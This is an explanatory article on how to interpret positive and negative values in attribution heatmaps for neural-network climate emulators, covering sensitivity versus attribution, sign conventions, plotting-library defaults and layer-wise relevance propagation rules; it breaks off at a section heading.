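# Reading positive and negative values in attribution heatmaps of climate fields

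## Why are heatmaps of climate fields ambiguous?

An attribution heatmap scores each cell of a neural network's input for its part in one of the network's outputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that many attribution methods were developed for image classification. There, researchers wanted to know which pixels had led a network to choose one label over another. Climate scientists now apply the same methods to networks that take in maps of temperature, pressure or wind. The values in those maps, the network's prediction and the attribution scores can each be negative, so a red or blue patch on the heatmap can be read in several ways.

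These networks are often climate emulators. A physical climate model computes the state of the atmosphere and ocean step by step from equations, usually on a supercomputer. An emulator is a neural network that learns to produce similar fields with much less computation, either from such a model's output or from a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model). The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, uses the word more broadly for any simpler approach that reproduces the behaviour of a complex model. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues explain in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) that machine-learning emulators learn statistical relationships directly from data.

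Emulators run much faster than physical climate models. In *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) ran a standard set of experiments that warm or cool the sea surface one patch at a time. The physical model needs 331 days for the full set on eight supercomputer nodes, while ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, needs 2.3 days on one graphics processor. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026) reports that a newer emulator, which couples the atmosphere to the ocean, runs roughly 40 times faster than its physical counterpart but poorly reproduces the rarest and heaviest rainfall.

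Nobody can tell how a climate emulator works from its equations. Its behaviour depends on somewhere between a million and a billion weights, and Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* that these weights have no physical labels. Heatmaps are one way to find out what such a network relies on.

### Anomalies, winds and photographs

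Much climate data consists of anomalies. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Anomalies vs. Temperature* defines a temperature anomaly as the observed temperature minus an average for the same place, usually over 30 years or more. A patch of tropical ocean at 27 °C where the average is 28 °C has an anomaly of −1 °C, so warm water can have a negative value.

In wind data, the sign shows direction. The data usually has two components, east–west and north–south, and by convention air moving east is positive and air moving west is negative. A gale from the east therefore has a large negative east–west value, which does not mean the wind is below normal. Quantities that cannot be negative in nature, such as humidity, can also take negative values once a modeller standardises them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

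Climate anomalies can be positive or negative, and zero means ordinary conditions. Photographs are simpler because their raw pixels record brightness, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning no light. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021) encountered this difference in *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator* when they tried to read heatmaps for a network that predicts North Atlantic sea surface temperature.

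An emulator returns a whole map, but most explanation methods need a single number to explain, called the scalar target. Higgs and colleagues describe the usual options as picking one element of the output or reducing several elements to one number, for instance by averaging over a region. If the target is the predicted temperature anomaly at one cell off Greenland, the heatmap is specific to that cell, and choosing another cell gives a different heatmap from the same input. The target itself can also be positive or negative, because the predicted anomaly may be above or below zero. For a photograph, the target is often the probability of a label, which is never negative.

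### Sensitivity and attribution

A heatmap can show either of two quantities. One is sensitivity, the slope of the target with respect to one input, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the target and xᵢ is the value at input cell i. It describes how the target responds to a small increase in that input. If the sensitivity at some cell is −0.3, warming that cell by 0.1 degrees would lower a predicted temperature by about 0.03 degrees.

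Attribution is a share of the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for an input x and a second, reference input x′, the baseline: it is a list of numbers A₁, …, Aₙ in which Aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction at x. The baseline stands for the absence of whatever is to get the credit or the blame. For photographs they suggest a black image. For anomalies a common choice is a map of zeros, and *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, equates that choice with climatology, the long-term average state. (Climate scientists also call the long-term average itself a "baseline". With a map of zeros the two uses of the word happen to coincide. Other baselines are possible, and they can change the sign of a score.)

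Many attribution methods aim for a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores add up to the network's output for the input map minus its output for the baseline. Suppose the network predicts +0.7 for today's map and +0.1 for a baseline map of zeros. The scores must then sum to +0.6, but they may include large positive and negative values that partly cancel.

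Sensitivity and attribution can differ even when no number is negative. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, but the input accounts for the output's whole rise from 0 to 1. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial example, in which capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The second has a much steeper slope, so an extra dollar should go there. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

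The terms used in the literature do little to distinguish the slope from the contribution. Ancona and colleagues call the slope a "local attribution" and the contribution a "global" one. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) uses "sensitivity map" for maps of either quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues use "Sensitivity" to name an axiom, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A figure's caption may therefore not make clear which quantity the colours represent.

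### Four signs and two colours

A reader of a climate heatmap has four signs to keep track of:

- the sign of the input: is this cell above or below normal?
- the sign of the sensitivity: would a small increase at this cell raise or lower the target?
- the sign of the attribution: did this cell's value push the target above or below its baseline level?
- the sign of the output: is the predicted value itself positive or negative?

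Heatmaps of climate fields are ambiguous because the same two colours tend to stand for different quantities. On NOAA's temperature maps, red areas were warmer than usual and blue areas cooler. On attribution heatmaps, Ancona and colleagues write, red usually marks features that contribute positively to the target and blue marks those that suppress it. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2022) uses red for a positive contribution in some panels and for a positive gradient, or sensitivity, in others. A reader used to weather maps will think of warm water on seeing a red patch over the tropical Pacific, even if the red shows a positive contribution or sensitivity.

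Heatmaps of photographs can also be ambiguous. Smilkov and colleagues found "considerable ambiguity" in how to turn signed values into colours. In their example, a white ball on a dark background gives a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative one, though the label is "ball" both times. Still, with raw pixels as input and a probability as the target, two of the four signs never vary, whereas all four vary in a field of anomalies.

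### The sign rule for a linear model

How the signs depend on one another is easiest to see in a linear model,

f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the slope with respect to xᵢ is the constant wᵢ. With a baseline of zeros, the output at the baseline is c. Subtracting it leaves

f(x) − f(0) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each input appears in exactly one term, so its share is that term: Aᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. Resetting xᵢ to zero and leaving everything else alone changes the output by the same amount, whatever the other inputs are. The choice of method hardly matters here. Ancona and colleagues prove that five common methods give identical scores on a linear model, among them Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its slope, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope along a straight path from the baseline and multiplies by the distance travelled. It follows that

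sign of Aᵢ = (sign of xᵢ) × (sign of wᵢ)

For a photograph with a black baseline, xᵢ is never negative, so an attribution never has the opposite sign to the slope. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge sizes but still get the direction right. With anomalies, xᵢ is negative wherever a cell is below normal, so the attribution and the slope have opposite signs there and the same confusion gives the wrong direction.

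The effect shows up in practice. Higgs and colleagues trained an emulator of the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, and compared sensitivities with scores from Input×Gradient and related methods. The signed values were almost uncorrelated (between −0.08 and 0.02). When they compared only magnitudes, the correlation reached 0.35. Mamalakis and colleagues used artificial sea surface temperature anomalies for which they knew the true contributions. In one sample, the gradient map is negative over the eastern tropical Pacific, where the true contribution is positive. Colder-than-normal water there would explain the difference, because a negative gradient times a negative anomaly gives a positive contribution.

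### Two cells, four cases

Take the smallest model that can go wrong in this way. Let a and b be the temperature anomalies at two cells, and let the target be

f = 2a − 3b

with zero as the baseline. Warming cell a raises the output and warming cell b lowers it. Each cell can be one degree warm or one degree cold.

| Cell | Anomaly | Slope | Attribution | Colour on the heatmap | Effect of a small warming on f |
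|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 (warm) | +2 | +2 | red | raises it |
| a | −1 (cold) | +2 | −2 | blue | raises it |
| b | +1 (warm) | −3 | −3 | blue | lowers it |
| b | −1 (cold) | −3 | +3 | red | lowers it |

In the last row, cell b is red because it is cold, which makes the output 3 higher than it would be with b at its average. If b warms by half a degree, to −0.5, its contribution drops from +3 to +1.5 and the output falls by 1.5. A reader who took red to mean "warmth here raises the output" would have predicted a rise.

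Red therefore means that warmth raises the output, and blue that warmth lowers it, only when the cell is warmer than normal, as in the first and third rows. Both readings are wrong when the cell is colder than normal, as in the second and fourth. The heatmap alone doesn't show which case applies, since the cells in the first and fourth rows are both red. In a linear model, a reader can recover the slope by putting the input map next to the heatmap and dividing the attribution by the anomaly. At b, dividing +3 by −1 gives the slope of −3.

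The sign of the output does not resolve the ambiguity either. If both cells are warm, f = 2 − 3 = −1, and the heatmap has a red cell even though the prediction is negative. If both are cold, f = −2 + 3 = +1, so the output is positive. Completeness holds in both cases.

Some researchers avoid the question by dropping the signs. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) describes a network that predicts the North Atlantic Oscillation, an index of the pressure contrast that influences Europe's winter weather. Each value in its heatmaps is the absolute value of the gradient multiplied by the absolute value of the temperature input. In the two-cell model, this method gives b a score of 3 whether it is warm or cold, although the warm anomaly lowers the output and the cold one raises it. Such a map can rank regions by the size of their influence, but it can't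 show whether they raise or lower the output.

### The same signs in a real emulator

Slopes of both signs are easy to find in working emulators. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, studied ACE2-ERA5, a version of ACE2 trained on reanalysis data. Their target was the global average net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, positive when energy flows into the Earth system. They warmed and cooled the sea surface by up to 2 °C in 109 patches, one at a time, and recorded how the target changed.

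Warming the subtropical East Pacific raised net radiation, because low clouds there thin out over warmer water and reflect less sunlight back to space. Warming the tropical West Pacific lowered net radiation, because the extra heat spreads through the upper air to the East Pacific, where it makes the air more stable and lets low clouds build up. Wu and colleagues found the same broad pattern in a version of ACE2 trained on output from a physical model, with negative slopes over the Indo-Pacific warm pool and positive slopes over the cooler subtropical oceans.

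Van Loon and colleagues then estimated the radiation for any temperature map by multiplying each cell's slope by its anomaly and adding up the products, weighted by area. This is the two-cell model extended to thousands of cells. The West Pacific corresponds to b. In a year when it is colder than normal, its contribution to net radiation is positive and would be red on a heatmap.

The linear sum is a rather poor approximation here, though, since it did not reproduce the decline in net radiation that the researchers expected from historical warming. The slopes also depended on whether they came from warm or cold patches. In most of the emulators and physical models, slopes from the warm patches alone implied falling radiation over the historical period, while slopes from the cold patches alone implied rising radiation (ACE2-ERA5 was an exception for its 2 °C warm patches). When a slope changes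 with the sign of the anomaly, a cell's contribution and its response to a little more warmth no longer come from the same number, so multiplying two signs is not enough to get from one to the other.

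## What can a positive or negative attribution mean?

Researchers read the sign of an attribution in at least four ways. A positive score can mean that the input raised the output, that it supported the prediction the network made, or that increasing the input would increase the output. Some researchers ignore the sign and look only at the size of the score. These readings often agree on a photograph, but on a map of anomalies the same cell can be positive under one reading and negative under another.

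### Four conventions

The contribution reading is the most literal: a positive value means that the input raised the output above its baseline level. The software package SHAP uses this reading in its image plots. It approximates Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all subsets of the other inputs. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* quotes the package's description, which says that red pixels increase the model's output, blue pixels decrease it, and the scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output over a set of background examples. This reading works best when the output has a unit. If an emulator predicts a temperature, a score of +0.3 means that the cell added 0.3 °C to the prediction.

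In the support reading, a positive value means that the input was evidence for the network's prediction. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, trained a network to tell male from female speakers using the raw sound wave, which has positive and negative values much as anomalies do. They explained its decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output back through the network layer by layer to the inputs. For a recording of a man that the network had classified correctly, red marked the moments that favoured "male" and blue those that favoured "female".

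The support reading suits classification, where people want to know why the network chose a particular category. Becker and colleagues tested it on a similar network that recognises spoken digits. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 77% when they set the 1% of the signal with the highest scores to zero. It fell to 85% when they removed the loudest 1%, and only to 92% when they removed a random 1%.

Under the magnitude reading, only the size of a score matters, so the sign can be dropped, as in the North Atlantic Oscillation study. This reading is suitable for ranking regions and for cases where the sign has no stable meaning, as with the white and dark balls in photographs.

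In the sensitivity reading, a positive score means that increasing the input will increase the output. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains gradient heatmaps this way, with the absolute value of the gradient giving the strength of the effect. This is correct for gradient heatmaps when the change in input is small. In *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI*, Tjoa, Khok and colleagues (2022) designed heatmaps to fit this reading by adjusting each one until adding it to the image raised the network's score for the correct class, relative to the other classes, by a set amount. Red in these heatmaps marks pixels to brighten, and blue marks pixels to darken. Adding heatmaps from standard methods generally did not help.

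### A negative prediction swaps the colours

The contribution and support readings give opposite signs when the prediction is negative. In the two-cell model f = 2a − 3b with both cells one degree warm, the contributions are +2 and −3 and the output is −1. Under the contribution reading, a is red and b is blue. Under the support reading, b should be red because it made the prediction negative. Dividing each contribution by the output changes +2 to −2 and −3 to +3, which swaps the colours.

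The table gives the scores under all four readings, first with both cells one degree warm and then with both one degree cold.

| Reading of the score | Both cells warm (output −1) | Both cells cold (output +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: the input raised the output | a: +2, b: −3 | a: −2, b: +3 |
| Support: the input favoured the prediction | a: −2, b: +3 | a: −2, b: +3 |
| Magnitude: only size matters | a: 2, b: 3 | a: 2, b: 3 |
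| Sensitivity: an increase would raise the output | a: +2, b: −3 | a: +2, b: −3 |

Only the contribution scores change between the two columns. The support scores stay the same because the contributions and the output change sign together. In a linear model like this one, a support heatmap is identical for a temperature pattern and its exact opposite.

Support scores also become unstable when the prediction is close to zero, which for an anomaly means close to normal. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.99, the contributions are +3 and −2.97 and the output is +0.03. Dividing each contribution by the output gives scores of +100 and −99. If b warms by 0.02 degrees, the output becomes −0.03 and the scores become −100 and +101. Multiplying the contributions by the sign of the output instead avoids the huge scores, but the colours still swap when the output crosses zero.

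The colours can even depend on whether the modeller writes the output as an anomaly or as a full temperature. If the average temperature at a place is 28 °C, an anomaly of −1 °C and a temperature of 27 °C are the same forecast. The contributions are +2 and −3 in both cases, because adding 28 to every output doesn't change the difference from the baseline. Dividing the contributions by an output of 27 keeps *a* red and *b* blue, but dividing them by an output of −1 swaps the colours.

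### Why classification hides the problem

A classifier usually has one output per category, and researchers usually explain the output for the predicted category. An input that raises this output also supports the prediction, so the contribution and support readings are the same.

Zero also has a natural meaning for a classifier. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that it marks the decision boundary between "cat" and "not a cat". Asking why a network classifies an image as a cat therefore means asking why its score is above zero, and many attribution methods implicitly use zero as the reference value.

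Regression, the prediction of a quantity, has no such boundary. Letzgus and colleagues therefore argue that users should choose the reference value as part of their question. For example, users might ask why a model predicts a price of $1,200 for an item that usually costs $1,000. The scores then divide up the $200 difference and are also in dollars. A score of −50 means that a feature lowered the predicted price by $50, which is the contribution reading. A classifier's output has no such unit, and according to Letzgus and colleagues, people often use its attributions only as a picture.

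Their auction example shows how much the reference value matters. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the model predicts the selling price, which is the higher bid. Each bidder gets credit for roughly half the price if it is measured from zero. But if the reference is the seller's base price of 1,000, the first bidder gets all the credit for the extra 100, because the second would not have paid even the base price.

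Climate anomalies are a mild case because zero stands for normal conditions, but zero is still not a decision boundary. A forecast of −1 °C is a prediction in its own right, and its heatmap has to show what lowered the temperature as well as what raised it.

### Turning quantities into categories

Some climate researchers have avoided negative predictions by turning regression into classification. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (Toms, 2019) brought LRP to the field with rules that pass back only the evidence in favour of a category. Toms found these rules poorly suited to regression, where a researcher wants to know which inputs raise the output and which lower it. The rules give every score the same sign as the output. One suggested workaround was to divide a continuous output into categories.

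In the paper's first example, Toms trained a network to sort maps of sea surface temperature anomalies into El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a climate cycle in the tropical Pacific. The water there is cold during La Niña, so cold water is evidence for the category "La Niña" and gets a positive score. If the network instead had to predict the Niño3.4 index, the average temperature anomaly over part of the tropical Pacific, the output during La Niña would be negative and the cold water would make a negative contribution. Using two categories amounts to switching from the contribution reading to the support reading, which changes the colour of the cold water on the heatmap.

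Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, did the same with a network that estimates the year from a global map of temperature or precipitation. An earlier version returned the year as a single number. The new one had 22 outputs, one for each decade, and they split each year between neighbouring decades. For example, 1984 became 0.9 for the decade centred on 1985 and 0.1 for the decade centred on 1975, which gives a weighted average of 1984. They called the switch "a necessity" because LRP was developed in work on classifiers. Each of their heatmaps explains only the decade with the highest score, though they checked that summing the heatmaps for all the decades leads to similar conclusions.

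Labe and Barnes (2021), in *Detecting climate signals using explainable AI with single-forcing large ensembles*, applied this design to simulations with different combinations of greenhouse gases and industrial aerosols. The North Atlantic was among the most important regions for the prediction. Its scores were highest in simulations where greenhouse gases rose while aerosols stayed at their 1920 level. In those simulations, a patch of the North Atlantic cools as the rest of the globe warms. A high score there shows that the local temperature helped to identify the decade, but not whether the water was unusually warm or cold.

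A positive score is even more ambiguous for decades in the middle of the range. A cell may support "the 2010s" because it is too warm for the 1990s or because it is too cool for the 2030s. The score is also no longer in years, so it doesn't show how much later the cell made the map look.

Letzgus and colleagues use the auction to illustrate a further objection. Suppose a classifier only has to decide whether the price P is above 1,000. It could compute P, P²/1000 or tanh(P − 1000) + 1000, since all three cross 1,000 at the same point. When the price is 1,100, they exceed 1,000 by 100, 210 and 1 respectively. An explanation of the classifier might divide up any of these amounts, but the seller's gain is 100.

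Converting a regression into a classification is no longer necessary for using LRP, and may never have been. Toms mentioned variants of LRP that include negative evidence. Letzgus and colleagues later applied LRP directly to regression, with a reference value the user chooses. They either trained a second network on the difference from that value or rewrote the last layers of the original network. Categories are still suitable for finding which regions identify a decade, but explaining the predicted number itself is better for finding what made a forecast warmer or colder.

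### A test of three treatments

An experiment might settle how to treat negative scores. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) compared three options for each of 14 attribution methods: leaving negative scores unchanged, so that they rank below zero; setting them to zero; or taking their absolute value.

The two-cell model shows why the handling of negative scores matters when ranking cells by importance. Suppose we add a third cell, c, that the model ignores. With a and b both at +1, the scores for a, b and c are +2, −3 and 0. Ranking by the raw scores puts c above b, and setting negative scores to zero ties them. Ranking by absolute value gives the correct order of importance, which is b, a, c.

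Schwenke and Atzmueller used 21 artificial datasets in which logic gates determine a true-or-false output. An AND gate, for example, is true only if all its inputs are. Each input was −1 or 1, or in some datasets one of four values from −1 to 1. Because the researchers had written the rules, they knew which inputs a network needed to reach its answer. Most datasets also contained inputs with no effect on the output. The researchers focused on networks that answered every case correctly. An attribution method failed on a case if any needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

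The table lists the treatment that worked best for each method and the percentage of cases in which the method still failed, averaged over the two classes.

| Best treatment of negative scores | Methods and failure rates |
|---|---|
| Leave as they stand | LRP-Rollout 35%, LRP-Transformer 36%, GradCAM 46%, attention 48%, GradCAM++ 50%, SHAP-IQ 52%, LRP-Transformer CLS 53% |
| Cut to zero | DeepLift 32%, feature permutation 35%, KernelSHAP 45%, LRP-Full 46% |
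| Take the absolute value | Integrated Gradients 26%, Guided GradCAM 28%, deconvolution 32% |

No single treatment suits every method. KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ are in different rows even though both build on Shapley values, and the variants of LRP are also in different rows from one another. Integrated Gradients had the lowest failure rate but still missed a needed input in about a quarter of cases.

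The results provide less evidence about what the sign means than the table might suggest. Attention weights are never negative, so the three treatments are the same for them. The main results also give failure rates only for the best treatment, so they don't show how much choosing it helped. The test measured whether an input mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the output. Integrated Gradients did best with absolute values, but its signs could still be right, since an input that lowers the output can matter as much as one that raises it. In a regression, cutting negative scores to zero would remove b, the larger of the two contributions.

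### What plotting software does with the sign

Many readers never see the raw scores, only a figure made with a plotting function's default settings. Captum, a library of attribution methods for neural networks, plots absolute values in shades of blue by default. It can also plot only positive scores (in green), only negative scores (in red), or both on a scale from red through white to green. A user who accepts the default adopts the magnitude reading, perhaps without noticing.

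SHAP's image plot has a setting for the colour map but none for choosing which sign to show. By default it shows positive values in red, whereas Captum's signed plots show negative values in red. Red can therefore have opposite meanings in figures from the two packages. Google Cloud's tool for explaining image models highlights only pixels with positive contributions by default.

Captum's plotting function can also hide attributions in climate fields. When an input has several channels, the function adds up their scores at each point before it applies the sign option. The channels are red, green and blue in a photograph, but in an emulator they may be variables such as temperature and pressure. If temperature scores +3 and pressure −3 at the same point, the sum is zero and the cell is blank, even in a plot of absolute values. Plotting each variable separately avoids this.

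Scaling can also change an attribution's apparent sign. Zennit is a library for LRP and related methods. Its plotting guide, *Visualizing Results*, describes a default colour map that runs from blue through white to red. Users can fit the map symmetrically around zero, which keeps white at zero, or stretch it from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores run from −1 to +3, white falls at +1 on a stretched map, and a cell that raised the output by 0.5 appears pale blue. An older version of the guide to Zennit notes that a heatmap scaled this way can look mostly negative.

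## Which explanation methods keep the sign?

Most attribution methods can give positive scores to some cells and negative scores to others in the same heatmap. Some cannot, because their designers built them for networks that detect objects and assumed that all the evidence would favour the object. A few methods produce negative scores that do not mean the cell lowered the output.

### Slopes, differences and averages

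The table lists six common methods, where f is the scalar target, x the input map and x′ the baseline.

| Method | Score for input i | What a positive score means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | A small increase in xᵢ would raise the output |
| Input×Gradient | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | Moving xᵢ to zero would lower the output, if the slope stayed constant |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average slope on the straight path from x′ to x | The change in xᵢ raised the output along that path |
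| DeepLIFT | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · modified slope | Much the same, but with a shortcut for the average slope |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ reset to x′ᵢ) | Resetting this input alone would lower the output |
| Shapley value | Average of f(S and i) − f(S) over subsets S of the other inputs | Adding this input raises the output on average |

The gradient keeps the sign of the slope, but users often remove it by taking the absolute value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes another common version, which squares the slope.

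Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU's slope is zero when its input is negative, so Input×Gradient can miss an input that switched the ReLU off. DeepLIFT instead replaces the slope at each neuron with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. For a ReLU this ratio is never negative, so using it doesn't reverse any signs.

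Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Not Just a Black Box* with two negative inputs. A function that matches their numbers is

f = 0.1 + 0.2 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)

The output is 0.5 at the baseline, where both inputs are zero. When both inputs are −1, the ReLU is inactive and the output is 0.1. The slope of the output with respect to each input is then zero, so Input×Gradient gives each input a score of zero, although together they lowered the output by 0.4. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give them scores of −0.13 and −0.27. On a climate map, the two inputs could be cold grid cells that switched off a warm-weather signal.

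The Shapley value of input i, for n inputs, is

Aᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S keep their actual values. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 15 or 20 inputs for most problems, so SHAP methods have to approximate the values for a map with thousands of cells.

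Two methods can both keep the sign and still give opposite signs. Suppose that two warm cells each raise the output, but that their effects interfere when both are warm:

f = a + b − 1.5 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is 0 when both cells are at zero, 1 when only one is at +1, and 0.5 when both are. With both at +1, resetting a alone would raise the output from 0.5 to 1, so occlusion gives a score of −0.5. Input×Gradient also gives −0.5. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give +0.25, because they divide the total rise of 0.5 between the two cells. Both results are correct, because the negative score reflects the effect of returning one cell to normal while the positive score is that cell's share of the total.

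### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP passes the output back through the network, dividing each neuron's portion among the neurons in the layer below. The portion R that a neuron receives is its relevance. Montavon, Samek and Müller compare the process to an electric current that splits at each junction without loss.

The rules for splitting differ. Neuron j receives inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢⱼ and has a constant bias bⱼ. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the neuron's total is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. A superscript + keeps only positive values and a superscript − only negative ones.

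| Rule | Relevance passed from neuron j to input i |
|---|---|
| z | (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ |
| epsilon | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign of zⱼ) · Rⱼ |
| gamma | As the z rule, but with each weight wᵢⱼ replaced by wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺ |
| alpha-beta | (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σzᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σzᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 |
| alpha-1-beta-0 | (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σzᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ |

An input's score is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it.

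The z rule looks unrelated to slopes, but in a ReLU network it gives the same scores as Input×Gradient. Take a network with one hidden layer, where hidden neuron j has the value hⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ) and the output is f = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ. The output's relevance is f itself. The z rule gives neuron j the relevance

Rⱼ = (vⱼhⱼ / f) · f = vⱼhⱼ

and passes (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · vⱼhⱼ from there to input i. If the neuron is active, hⱼ equals zⱼ and the two cancel, which leaves xᵢwᵢⱼvⱼ. If it is inactive, hⱼ is zero and the input gets nothing. Adding up the active neurons gives

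Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σ wᵢⱼvⱼ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues show that the values of the intermediate layers cancel in the same way in deeper networks. Their proof requires that the total zⱼ in the denominator include the bias and that the starting relevance equal the output's value, which for a classifier is the score before it is converted to a probability.

The sign of a score can depend on whether the denominator includes the bias. For example, suppose f = ReLU(a + 2) and a cold cell has the value a = −1. The output is 1, but it would be 2 at a = 0, so the cell lowered it by 1. With the bias in the denominator, the cell's score is (−1 / 1) · 1 = −1, the same as Input×Gradient. Without it, the score is (−1 / −1) · 1 = +1, which is positive even though the cell lowered the output. Leaving out the bias has some appeal because the scores then add up to the full output, as Letzgus and colleagues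 note.

The epsilon rule avoids dividing by values near zero by adding a small number to the denominator zⱼ. This number has the same sign as zⱼ, so it shrinks each portion without reversing its sign. But different neurons' portions shrink by different amounts, so the sum could still change sign if the portions nearly cancel. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing Input×Gradient instead, which gives the result for ε = 0 without division.

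Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule in effect replaces each neuron's slope with its output divided by its input. The two are equal for a ReLU, but not for some other kinds of neuron. A sigmoid neuron, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, has a positive slope everywhere, but at an input of −1 its output is 0.27 and the ratio is −0.27. The rule then reverses the sign of everything that passes through the neuron. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid neurons, and they suspected that very large ratios at inputs near zero caused this.

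### When every score takes the output's sign

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule was popular in early climate studies because it gives smooth heatmaps. It also gives every input the sign of the output, which is the problem Toms encountered with regression. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) explain why in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. The fraction zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σzᵢⱼ⁺ is never negative, so a neuron can only pass on relevance with the same sign as its own. The output's relevance is the output itself, so if the output is negative, every neuron in every layer down to the inputs receives negative or zero relevance.

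A small network shows how misleading this can be:

f = 2 · ReLU(a) − 3 · ReLU(b)

With a = b = 1, the output is 2 − 3 = −1. Cell a raised it by 2 and cell b lowered it by 3. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule keeps only the positive contribution, so a's neuron gets (2 / 2) · (−1) = −1 and b's neuron gets 0. Each neuron passes its relevance straight down to its cell, so cell a receives −1 even though it raised the output, and cell b, the only reason the output is negative, receives 0.

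The heatmap is also wrong under the support reading, in which a negative score marks evidence against the prediction. Every score takes the output's sign, so the −1 for a does not show that a is evidence against the negative prediction, although it is. The heatmap also leaves b blank, even though b is evidence for the prediction.

Other settings of the alpha-beta rule can show both signs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1, partly because negative scores can then express contradicting evidence. In the example, cell a then scores −2 and cell b scores +1. These signs follow the support reading, since b supported the negative prediction and a opposed it. Someone who expects the contribution reading would misinterpret the signs of both cells.

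The gamma rule is harder to interpret because the signs of its scores can depend on γ. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes the rule as favouring positive contributions over negative ones. At γ = 0 it is the same as the z rule and gives the correct contributions, +2 and −3. At γ = 0.25 the contributions to the output neuron become 2.5 and −3, which sum to −0.5, and the scores grow to +5 and −6. At γ = 0.5 the sum is zero, so the scores are undefined. At γ = 1 the sum is +1 and the scores are −4 and +3, so both signs are reversed. As γ increases further, the scores approach −1 and 0, which are the scores from alpha-1-beta-0.

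This cannot happen at an active hidden neuron whose inputs are all non-negative, because its total is already positive and the gamma rule only increases it. The risk arises when the total is negative, as it is at the output here, or when some inputs are negative, as in the first layer of a climate network.

One remedy, tested by Mamalakis and colleagues, is to apply the z rule in the fully connected layers near the output and alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers below, which scan the map for local patterns. In the example, the z rule gives the two hidden neurons +2 and −3, and alpha-1-beta-0 passes those values down unchanged. The combination distinguishes positive from negative contributions near the output and keeps the smoothness of alpha-1-beta-0 in the layers below. It still misses some negative contributions, because it assigns zero to any input that only lowers a hidden neuron's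 activation.

### Methods that discard negative evidence

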